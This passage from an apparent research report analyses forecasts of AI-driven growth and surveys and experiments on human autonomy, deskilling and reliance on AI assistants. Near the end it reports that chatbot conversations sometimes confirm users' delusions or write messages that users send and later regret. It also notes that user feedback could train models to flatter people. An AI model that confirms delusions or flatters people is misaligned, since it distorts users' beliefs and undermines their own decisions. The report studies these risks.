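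More fundamentally, GATE counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it, with no delay while firms learn to use the technology. Its growth rates are therefore closer to a forecast of what AI would make possible than of what would happen. A growth simulation by RAND has a similar limit. It puts average annual growth 3.8 percentage points higher if AI can fully replace workers than if it only assists them, but RAND calls this an upper bound because the simulation assumes safe and successful deployment.

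Growth would not necessarily raise most people's wages. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of economic forecasts, includes simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI can do all work within 20 years. In these simulations, output grows by about 18 percent a year, while wages fall by about 85 percent because human labour is no longer scarce.

### Why electrification took decades

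New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. A few firms try the technology first, others copy them once they see it work, and growth slows when only reluctant firms or unsuitable uses remain. The usual formula is

*A*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *A* is the share of firms using the technology at time *t*, *K* the share that will ever use it, *r* the speed of adoption and *t*₀ the year in which adoption reaches half of *K*.

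Use of a new technology can spread well before output rises. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still drove less than 5 percent of the machinery in American factories. They drove more than half by about 1920, and factory productivity surged in the following decade. That surge came about four decades after the first power stations opened and about two decades after factories began to install motors in large numbers.

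*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, explains the delay. Early adopters often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then occupy a single storey, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Owners had little reason to switch while their old buildings were still usable, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design the new ones.

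### Will AI spread faster than electricity?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect AI to take decades to spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use those methods, and the slow process by which organisations adopt the products and change how they work. They think this last process sets the pace because it depends on people and institutions.

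Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One example is a tool that many American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed about two thirds of cases when researchers tested it. Such a failure gives hospitals good reason to be cautious, and regulators often require them to be. They add that developers need experience with real use to make a product reliable, and can gain it only as fast as the product can be used safely. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider the rapid spread of chatbots a counterexample, because most of the many people who had tried one by 2024 used it for only a small part of their work.

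The main reply is that AI does not need new factories. It reaches users over existing networks and, as Sarma and colleagues noted, could help with its own deployment. Engineers had to redesign factories before electric motors were useful, but an AI agent might itself read a firm's old manuals, connect its incompatible databases and train its staff. If so, reorganising would cost less as AI improved, and the experience of the 1900s would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

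How far AI spreads depends on why people still do a task. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño recorded four barriers: the task needs physical presence, the law requires a person to take responsibility, the client wants a person they can trust, or an AI agent cannot reach the necessary data and systems. Better AI alone could remove much of the last barrier. But where the law requires a radiologist to sign a report, even very capable AI can't sign it unless the law changes.

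They also compared 101 countries and found that the use of Anthropic's model Claude correlates closely with the share of work that agents could do (*r* = 0.86). They had predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs would suggest, but the data did not support this prediction. These results favour the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, since they suggest that AI has already reached much of the work that suits it. But the data cover only one company's product and don't show what people gain from using it.

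### Use and output in 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI. The share of firms answering yes to the same question rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok, both from August 2026.

If we fit the S-curve to these two points and assume that every firm will eventually use AI, half of firms will use it in a little over three years and 90 percent in about nine. That is much faster than electrification. But if only half of firms will ever use AI, the same two points imply that adoption will level off within about five years. After one more year, the two curves would be at 29 and 28 percent, too close to distinguish with a survey, so the early part of an S-curve is a poor guide to its ceiling.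 The Census Bureau also counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write letters the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI.

McKinsey, a consultancy, reports in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are scaling up their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The data on profits look less impressive: the share of respondents who see any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That share could stay flat even if gains grew at companies that already had some, and new systems cost money before they earn any. Still, we would expect this pattern if companies can install AI faster than they can reorganise around it.

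The clearest example comes from software, where AI is strongest and the product can be made without a factory. In *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), MIT Sloan reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

The bottleneck formula fits these figures well. Suppose coding became 2.8 times as fast and the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before. A 30 percent rise in releases would then mean that coding had been about 36 percent of the work:

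1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) = 1.30

Even if coding were instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56 percent. This is a rough illustration, because 180 percent is the top of the range and more activity isn't the same as faster work. The download data suggest a bottleneck outside the firm, since users have limited time for new programs.

So far, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor much more on output than on use. AI has reached firms and countries faster than electric motors did, but the resulting gains in output are small. A few years of data are too little to tell whether the delay will last five years or forty, and the studies mostly cover AI that needed close supervision. If agents learn to do the testing and planning as well, the 64 percent of software work that AI left over will shrink.

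### Growth forecasts from five groups

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from March 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public to forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They also asked for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and costs no more than human labour.

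The median forecast was growth of about 2.5 percent a year over the next few years, while official and private forecasts were typically 2.0 percent. The table combines the two groups of AI experts, as Karger and colleagues do in most of their analysis.

| Group | Growth in 2025–2029 | Growth in 2045–2049 | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
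| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

If AI progresses rapidly, the experts forecast growth of around 4 percent, close to US growth in the two decades after the Second World War. No group's median forecast is close to the growth rates in GATE. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 a 61 percent chance. Their most common reason for still expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly, and many cited electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents.

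The economists expect larger changes in work. If AI progresses rapidly, their median forecast is that the share of adults who work or look for work will fall from 62 percent now to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also expect workers' share of national income to fall from about 55 to 45 percent.

The median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. The typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent for growth in the late 2040s after rapid AI progress, with a 10 percent chance of growth below that range and a 10 percent chance of growth above it. Karger and colleagues found that most of the total spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent of the spread, and disagreement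 about how likely the scenarios are accounted for 0.3 percent.

That result conflicts less than it may seem with the comparison of the growth models, in which the number of tasks that AI takes over mattered most. The scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but not how much of that work firms will give it, so two economists can accept the same scenario and still expect very different amounts of automation.

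These forecasts have limitations. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and received 147 completed surveys, a response rate of 3 percent. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which the researchers acknowledge may have pulled answers towards the historical average. The rapid scenario describes AI only up to 2030, so each respondent had to imagine the next twenty years of progress.

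The economists' forecasts for the rapid-progress scenario are also hard to reconcile with the scenario itself. Their medians imply that the US economy in 2050 would be 25 percent larger than in their main forecast. Under the bottleneck formula, AI would need to eliminate only a fifth of working time to produce that gain, or about a quarter after allowing for the smaller workforce. Yet in this scenario, from 2030 machines can do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as people. The economists must therefore expect either that firms will leave much of that ability unused for twenty years or that the remaining human tasks will severely limit output. They expect generative AI to assist 62 percent of working hours by 2050, so they seem to think people will use AI for most of the day and still do most of the work themselves.

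## Surveys about human autonomy

Growth forecasts do not cover whether people will still control their own decisions in 2050, or whether they will be able to make good ones without help. Several organisations have asked experts and the public about one or both of these topics, but nearly all the answers concern the next ten or twenty years.

### Control over decisions in 2035

In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Pew Research Center and Elon University canvassed technologists, business and policy leaders, researchers and activists for *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023). They asked whether the design of AI systems in 2035 would make it easy for people to control most of the decisions in their lives that involve technology. Of the 540 people who responded, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes.

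Anderson and Rainie call the canvassing nonscientific. They invited people from a database of experts instead of drawing a random sample, so the 56 percent figure applies only to the people who replied.

Even with a random sample, the figure would be hard to interpret. Respondents had to choose yes or no, so we can't tell how sure they were. If they had all thought there was a 55 percent chance that the answer was no, they would all have chosen no. Elon University's *Anonymous Responses* (2023) describes the 44 percent as people who "hope or expect" that systems will allow easy control, so some of them may have been stating a wish. The question was also about the situation in 2035, not a change from 2022. One retired computer science lecturer wrote that the public had lost control "a long time ago". Someone with that view could answer no without expecting people to lose any more control.

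Those who answered no gave three main reasons. The first was that the companies and governments behind the systems have little incentive to give users control. Christopher Savage, a legal specialist, expected most AI systems to come from organisations that want to steer people's decisions. The second was that people prefer convenience. Paul Jones, an information scientist, pointed out that people can override the default settings of a search engine but rarely do. The third was that the technology is too complex and opaque for ordinary users to direct.

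On the other side, many argued that people have always adapted to new tools, and that regulation, better design and digital literacy would solve the problems. Marc Rotenberg, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, predicted that laws would set high standards for human oversight and that systems failing to meet them would be shut down. Others expected companies to protect users' control because customers would demand it. A third group said that some tools would give people more control and others less, which gives little support for a yes answer.

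The argument about customers conflicts with the argument about convenience, because companies will compete to offer control only if enough people want it, and Jones's example suggests that many don't. Laws could protect control without that demand, so Rotenberg's argument is stronger than the one about customers, though it depends on governments passing and enforcing such laws.

An anonymous policy professional described how people might keep control even as it came to matter less. A hospital patient can refuse a treatment, but the doctors choose the options and she can't easily tell whether they left one out. If AI systems give very good advice, people may follow it almost every time, and the control they keep may only let them make slightly worse decisions. It is unclear whether someone who expects this should answer yes or no when a survey asks if people will keep control.

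### Twelve human capacities

From late December 2024 to 1 February 2025, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked about abilities as well as control. Respondents judged how the "coming Humanity-Plus-AI future" would affect twelve capacities by 2035, compared with "when humans were not operating with advanced AI tools". The center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025) gives the answers of 301 experts, who again were not a random sample.

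In July 2025 the center asked 1,005 American adults the same questions in a second survey. These results can represent the wider population because the polling firm recruited its panel mostly from randomly chosen addresses and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Public opinion on being human in 2035* (2025) puts the margin of error at 3.5 percentage points.

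The table shows the percentage of each group that expected more negative than positive change, and the percentage that expected the reverse.

| Capacity | Experts: negative | Experts: positive | Public: negative | Public: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual agency | 44 | 29 | 49 | 11 |
| Decision-making and problem-solving | 30 | 40 | 48 | 16 |
| Thinking deeply about complex concepts | 50 | 21 | 53 | 14 |
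| Thinking about one's own thinking | 36 | 27 | 53 | 10 |
| Curiosity and capacity to learn | 29 | 42 | 38 | 24 |
| Innovative thinking and creativity | 30 | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| Confidence in one's own abilities | 48 | 16 | 43 | 17 |
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50 | 14 | 55 | 9 |
| Empathy and moral judgment | 45 | 12 | 49 | 8 |
| Mental well-being | 45 | 14 | 42 | 12 |
| Identity, meaning and purpose | 39 | 18 | 42 | 9 |
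| Trust in shared values and norms | 48 | 10 | 41 | 9 |

Most of the remaining respondents expected equal amounts of good and bad change, or little change. Between 10 and 15 percent of the public said they didn't know.

The share of experts who expect mostly negative change does not exceed 50 percent in any of the twelve areas, and it is only 36 percent for thinking about one's own thinking. The center therefore overstates the result when it writes that most of the experts expect mostly negative change in nine areas. Elon University's *Technology experts worry about the future of being human* (2025) reports that, for the overall effect on "being human", half of the experts expected good and bad changes in fairly equal measure, 23 percent expected mostly bad changes, and 16 percent expected mostly good ones.

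The survey's item on individual agency, defined as the ability to act independently in the world, comes closest to measuring control. Experts leaned towards expecting AI to reduce people's agency but improve their decision-making. These views are compatible, since a person may make better decisions with AI while companies have more influence over what she decides. The Imagining the Digital Future Center says many experts saw a "paradox of control", in which people feel that AI improves their lives while it steers their choices to suit someone else. Lior Zalmanson of Tel Aviv University warned that people would believe they were commanding perfect digital servants while giving up control to the companies behind those servants.

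Other experts discussed agency in terms of skill. Annette Markham of Utrecht University predicted that people would get worse at processing information unaided because they would no longer practise it constantly. The agency item therefore mixes control over decisions with the skill to make them alone.

Three times as many members of the public expected negative change in decision-making as expected positive change, while the experts leaned positive. Similar shares of the two groups expected negative change in agency, but experts were more than twice as likely as the public to expect a gain. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) mentions only the similarity, listing agency among the areas where the groups were about equally concerned. The center also found that more educated Americans were more pessimistic about AI's effects on these capacities, even though educated people tend to be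 more hopeful about new technology.

### LEAP's twenty-year questions

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members whether, over the next 20 years, AI would make people better or worse at solving problems, making difficult decisions, forming meaningful relationships and thinking creatively. These questions were about abilities, so the answers are not direct evidence about control.

The experts were fairly hopeful. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 72.7 percent expected people to get better at solving problems and 58.3 percent expected them to get better at making difficult decisions. But 68.4 percent expected people to get worse at forming relationships. Superforecasters were about as hopeful as the experts on problem-solving, at 69.8 percent, and less worried about relationships, at 50.9 percent. LEAP began with only 60 superforecasters, and in a random sample of that size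 a percentage could be off by about 13 points either way. The gap on problem-solving is therefore negligible, while the gap on relationships is harder to attribute to chance.

Members of the public were less hopeful than the experts about problem-solving and decisions. A year earlier, Pew Research Center had asked American adults about the same four abilities without setting a date. Their answers, reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), were even more pessimistic.

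| Expected effect of AI | LEAP experts | LEAP public | Pew, US adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 48.6% | 29% |
| Better at difficult decisions | 58.3% | 36.9% | 19% |
| Worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 66.7% | 50% |

The LEAP public was almost evenly divided about difficult decisions, with 39 percent expecting people to get worse at making them. In the Pew Research Center survey, 40 percent of adults expected people to get worse at this and 19 percent expected them to get better. Pew also found that 53 percent expected AI to make people less able to think creatively, while 16 percent expected an improvement.

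About a fifth of Pew's respondents were unsure or did not answer, which lowers all of its percentages. Leaving them out raises the share who expect worse relationships to about 63 percent, close to LEAP's figure, but raises the share who expect better decisions only to 24 percent, far below LEAP's 36.9. Attitudes may have changed during the year, but the people who answer LEAP's long forecasting surveys may also be unusually interested in AI. LEAP's and Pew's public samples also differ on the broader question of whether AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. In LEAP, 57.5 percent of experts, 69.8 percent of superforecasters and 42.0 percent of the public expected that it would. In another Pew survey, which Portfolio summarises, 56 percent of AI experts and only 17 percent of American adults did. Pew's figures are therefore probably a better guide to what ordinary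 Americans think.

### Why the Elon and LEAP experts seem to disagree

Elon's and LEAP's experts agreed more than they appear to in the summaries, where only Elon's experts seem to fear for human abilities. Both groups leaned towards improvement in decision-making and problem-solving, and both were pessimistic about how people will deal with one another. Elon's experts sound more pessimistic partly because the center also asked about agency, deep thinking, identity and other subjects that LEAP left out.

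The results still differ in degree. On decisions, 40 percent of Elon's experts expected mostly positive change, while 58.3 percent of LEAP's expected improvement. Part of that gap may come from the answer choices, since a quarter of Elon's experts chose "fairly equal positive and negative change". The samples may also matter, since Elon's experts come from many fields, and nearly 200 of its respondents wrote essays, mostly about problems they foresaw, while LEAP's experts are mainly AI specialists and economists. The 18-point gap between the expert groups is about the same as the gap between the LEAP public and Pew's adults on difficult decisions, so differences of this size can arise even when both surveys are meant to represent the public.

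The surveys also differ in time horizon, which was about ten years for Elon and 20 for LEAP. A teacher who expects students to stop thinking for themselves by 2035, but expects schools to have found a remedy by 2046, would give a negative answer to Elon and a positive one to LEAP. Her answers could also be the reverse, if she expects AI to help people at first but thinks they will slowly lose the habit of deciding for themselves. Finding out which pattern experts expect would require asking the same people about both dates.

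The meaning of "better" matters most for forecasts of human autonomy. Suppose a person can solve 60 out of 100 problems today. In 20 years she can solve 90 with an AI assistant but only 50 without one. Whether she has become better at solving problems depends on whether the assistant's help counts, and LEAP's question doesn't specify this. Many members probably pictured people using AI, since most people will use it to solve their problems.

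The wording of Elon University's survey suggests, but doesn't establish, that it was asking about unaided ability. The contents page of the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) lists "native" decision-making, creativity and capacity to learn, but the question about decision-making didn't include the word "native". Some experts expected people to learn things from AI that would help them choose well on their own. Others expected AI to take over minor tasks and leave people more time for important ones, a benefit that lasts only while people have the AI. Experiments can measure ability with and without AI separately by testing people after taking the assistant away, and survey organisers could separate the two by asking about each.

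### Extinction or permanent disempowerment

The most widely quoted figure about a loss of human control comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts asked respondents how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent in 2023 and, as Portfolio reports, 10 percent in the December 2024 round.

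Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change of opinion can move the median from 5 to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites the 16.2 percent figure for 2023. When the organisers combined all versions of the question in 2024, 51 percent of respondents had given at least 10 percent, just enough to put the median at 10.

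AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that each respondent received one of three versions at random. One was limited to the next 100 years, so it is one of the few survey questions to cover the whole century. The version that produced the 10 percent figure had no time limit. A third, which Grace and colleagues describe, specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Its median in 2023 was 10 percent, twice that of the general version, even though losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. The answers are evidently rough, and AI Impacts says there is little reason to think them highly reliable.

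The 2023 median was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people, so people with a special interest in the danger do not explain the result. The choice of sample can still matter a great deal. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question, and the mean answer was 50.5 percent.

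However accurate the 10 percent is, it is not a forecast of disempowerment, because the question combines two outcomes:

P(either outcome) = P(extinction) + P(severe, permanent disempowerment without extinction)

A researcher who answers 10 percent to the combined question about extinction and disempowerment may think extinction has a 9 percent chance and disempowerment 1 percent, or the reverse. The group's median also can't be split into separate medians for the two outcomes. Suppose one researcher gives extinction 10 percent and disempowerment zero, a second reverses those numbers, and a third gives both zero. The median for the combined question is 10 percent, but the median for each outcome on its own is zero.

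The question also counts only disempowerment that is about as permanent and severe as extinction, which leaves out most of what people usually mean by a loss of autonomy. Other questions in the 2024 round came closer to ordinary losses. Portfolio reports that 77 percent of respondents thought the large-scale manipulation of public opinion over the next 30 years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and about 70 percent thought the same of authoritarian governments using AI to control their populations. However, these answers measure how worried researchers are, and researchers can worry a lot about events they think are unlikely.

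Elon University's newest canvassing drew 386 responses. According to Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026), the experts warned that the biggest risk is people slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI for decisions. A researcher who was certain this would happen, but thought people could later reverse it, could still answer the AI Impacts question with 0 percent.

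## Experiments and observations of people who use AI assistants

Some researchers have given people an AI assistant, taken it away, and then compared their results with those of people who worked without it. Other researchers have searched real conversations for signs that users are letting the assistant make judgments for them. Nearly all of this evidence covers minutes, weeks or months, while forecasts of human autonomy in 2050 depend on what happens over decades.

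### Tests after the assistant is gone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in autumn 2023 in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in three groups. One group had only textbooks and notes. The second used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The trial consisted of four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15 percent of the term's curriculum, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

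GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48 percent, and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the later exam, which students took without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 percent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group showed no detectable loss. Higher practice scores therefore did not reliably indicate that students had learned more.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers on Trio, a code library new to all of them. Half had an assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group did not finish the programming significantly faster.

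To compare results from different tests, researchers often divide the gap between two groups' averages by the typical spread of individual scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard deviation

Shen and Tamkin found an effect size (*d*) of 0.74. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer who learned without AI did better than about 77 percent of those who learned with it. But each group had only 26 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

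Larger experiments found a smaller effect. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked 354 Americans to solve 12 fraction problems, with or without OpenAI's GPT-5, and then three more without it. The AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems, compared with 74 percent for the control group (*d* = 0.45). But the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers, so this removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group.

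Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment by testing everyone before the AI group got its assistant. Among the 585 people they analysed, the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 percent (*d* = 0.20). In the first experiment, the AI group had also skipped more of the final problems, which the researchers took as a sign that people were giving up more easily. In the second, the groups skipped 10 and 7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

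*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research, including trials by Barcaui, by Contractor and Reyes, and by Kumar and colleagues. These trials tested other uses of AI, and two of them followed people for longer.

| Trial | People | Use of AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barcaui | 120 | Unrestricted chatbot for studying | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test after 45 days |
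| Contractor and Reyes | 211 | Access to an assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher without AI, with most of the gain remaining after a week |
| Kumar and colleagues | 968 | AI coached people as they practised empathic communication | 0.98 standard deviations better on most measures |

AI assistance can therefore leave people either more able or less able to manage without it. Fan also cites a review of 56 studies, only 21 percent of which had enough participants to meet a minimum standard. Another review Fan cites found signs of publication bias, so the published effects, whether positive or negative, may be overstated.

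### Asking for answers or explanations

People's results seem to depend heavily on what they ask the AI to do. Half of the AI users whom Shen and Tamkin observed relied on the assistant to write or fix their code, and they averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The other half asked for explanations or asked only about concepts, and they averaged about 69 percent, slightly more than the people who had no AI. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 percent.

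These comparisons are weaker than they look because people chose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' study, a third group of users, who had the assistant but said they ignored it, solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. Having an assistant without using it is very unlikely to teach anyone fractions, so most of that difference must come from differences between the people in the two groups. Skill or motivation could also explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

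The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decide what the AI does. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, so Bastani and colleagues could attribute the difference in exam results to the tutor's safeguards. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an earlier experiment with 274 people, in which learning gains were 17 percent with ChatGPT's hints and about 2 percent without help.

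Agents, which do the work themselves instead of advising, may make learning harder. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. The agent users built better games at first but understood their own code much less well (*d* above 0.80). When they had to extend the game without the agent, they did only slightly better than the chatbot users, despite starting from better code. The experiment had no group without AI, so it compares only two kinds of help.

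The students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they knew they understood less. A design that protects learning therefore has to compete with products people like better. Fan reports that in about 47 percent of 574,740 student conversations with Claude, students asked for an output and took it with little further discussion. Students who want answers can stop using a tutor that gives only hints, unless a teacher controls which tool they use.

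### Doctors who work with AI

People may also lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A 2025 study at four Polish centres compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before the centres introduced it for routine use and some afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a common type of these growths, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation, since a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients.

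A Norwegian trial did not confirm it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
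| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 0.93 times those in the first (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of 0.73, just outside that range.

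Both studies may be right. The AI did not help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more polyps, so these doctors may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths, which are among those that AI helps doctors find. The Norwegian study did not randomise the order of its periods, and three of the inexperienced doctors performed no more than 25 colonoscopies each after the AI was removed.

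Whether doctors learn with AI from the beginning could also matter. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better on their own than those who learned conventionally. But they compared only six doctors, using past records.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

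A person can lose autonomy without losing any skill, for example by acting on a false belief that a chatbot encouraged. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and two academic groups, examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for this kind of loss. It defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

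Researchers can rarely see a user's values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mainly counted conversations with the potential to disempower. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on three problems:

- **Distorted reality:** in severe cases, the AI confirms a delusion, such as a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
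- **Distorted value judgments:** the user asks the AI to decide what is right or wrong, or who is a good person.
- **Distorted actions:** the user leaves personal decisions to the AI, such as what to write to a partner, and appears to send its words unchanged.

Severe potential for distorted reality was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two problems was rarer but still occurred in more than one in 10,000. Moderate cases were much more common. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the problems, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. Technical work lowers the overall rate because it makes up so much of Claude's use.

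Some conversations contained evidence that the harm had happened. About 0.048 percent of conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on a conspiracy theory. In another 0.018 percent, users had taken actions that did not reflect their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as minimums because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot.

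The severe rates could also be too high. In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but a "severe" rating counted as a match when the human chose "moderate". Severe cases are so rare that even a low error rate matters. If the model wrongly labelled one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the 0.076 percent.

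A rate per conversation doesn't show how many people are affected. Suppose someone has 500 conversations a year and each has a 0.076 percent chance of severe reality distortion. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such conversation is about 32 percent. The true share of users affected is probably much lower, because vulnerable people are likely to have many of these conversations and most people are likely to have none. To find out, researchers would need to follow users instead of counting conversations.

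In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average. People usually rate a reply before they know how the advice turns out, so the ratings are weak evidence that the advice helped them. But companies use such feedback in training, so models could learn to flatter people or make decisions for them. Moderate and severe cases also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and different kinds of users may have been leaving ratings by the end of that period.

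### How much people delegate and how much they want to

Most use of AI still involves some back and forth. Fan cites an analysis of Claude conversations in which people worked with the model on about 57 percent of tasks and handed over the other 43 percent. These figures don't measure how closely people check the results or how often they step in once an agent has started work.

Studies of doctors show that checking an AI's advice is hard. Sánchez describes experiments in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, and a trial in which bad advice misled even doctors trained in AI. In another trial, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Keeping a person in charge does not by itself produce good decisions, because people can follow an AI's wrong advice and fail to benefit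 from its correct advice.

In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported less control over the design of their code when they used AI, and said they more often lost track of what the code was supposed to do. But they reported solving hard problems independently about as often as before. These are impressions, and developers may not notice a gradual loss of skill.

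Workers may not want to keep all their tasks. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University study, surveyed 1,500 US workers between January and May 2025 about 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task completely for them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1 percent of all tasks and for 17.1 percent of tasks in arts, design and media. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

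The researchers also used a five-level scale of human involvement, from a task that AI handles alone to one that requires a person throughout. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. For 47.5 percent of tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary. They chose the same level for 26.9 percent and less for the remaining quarter.

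Not all of these answers should be read as preferences. Shao and colleagues present the involvement levels as what workers want, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who would gladly hand over a task but doubts that AI can do it alone should choose a high level. Distrust of AI's accuracy and reliability was also the most common concern among workers who spoke negatively about using it. Some of the apparent demand for human involvement may therefore disappear if AI becomes more reliable. The question about full automation is a better guide to what workers want because it asked them to assume that the AI could do the task.

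### Gains in autonomy

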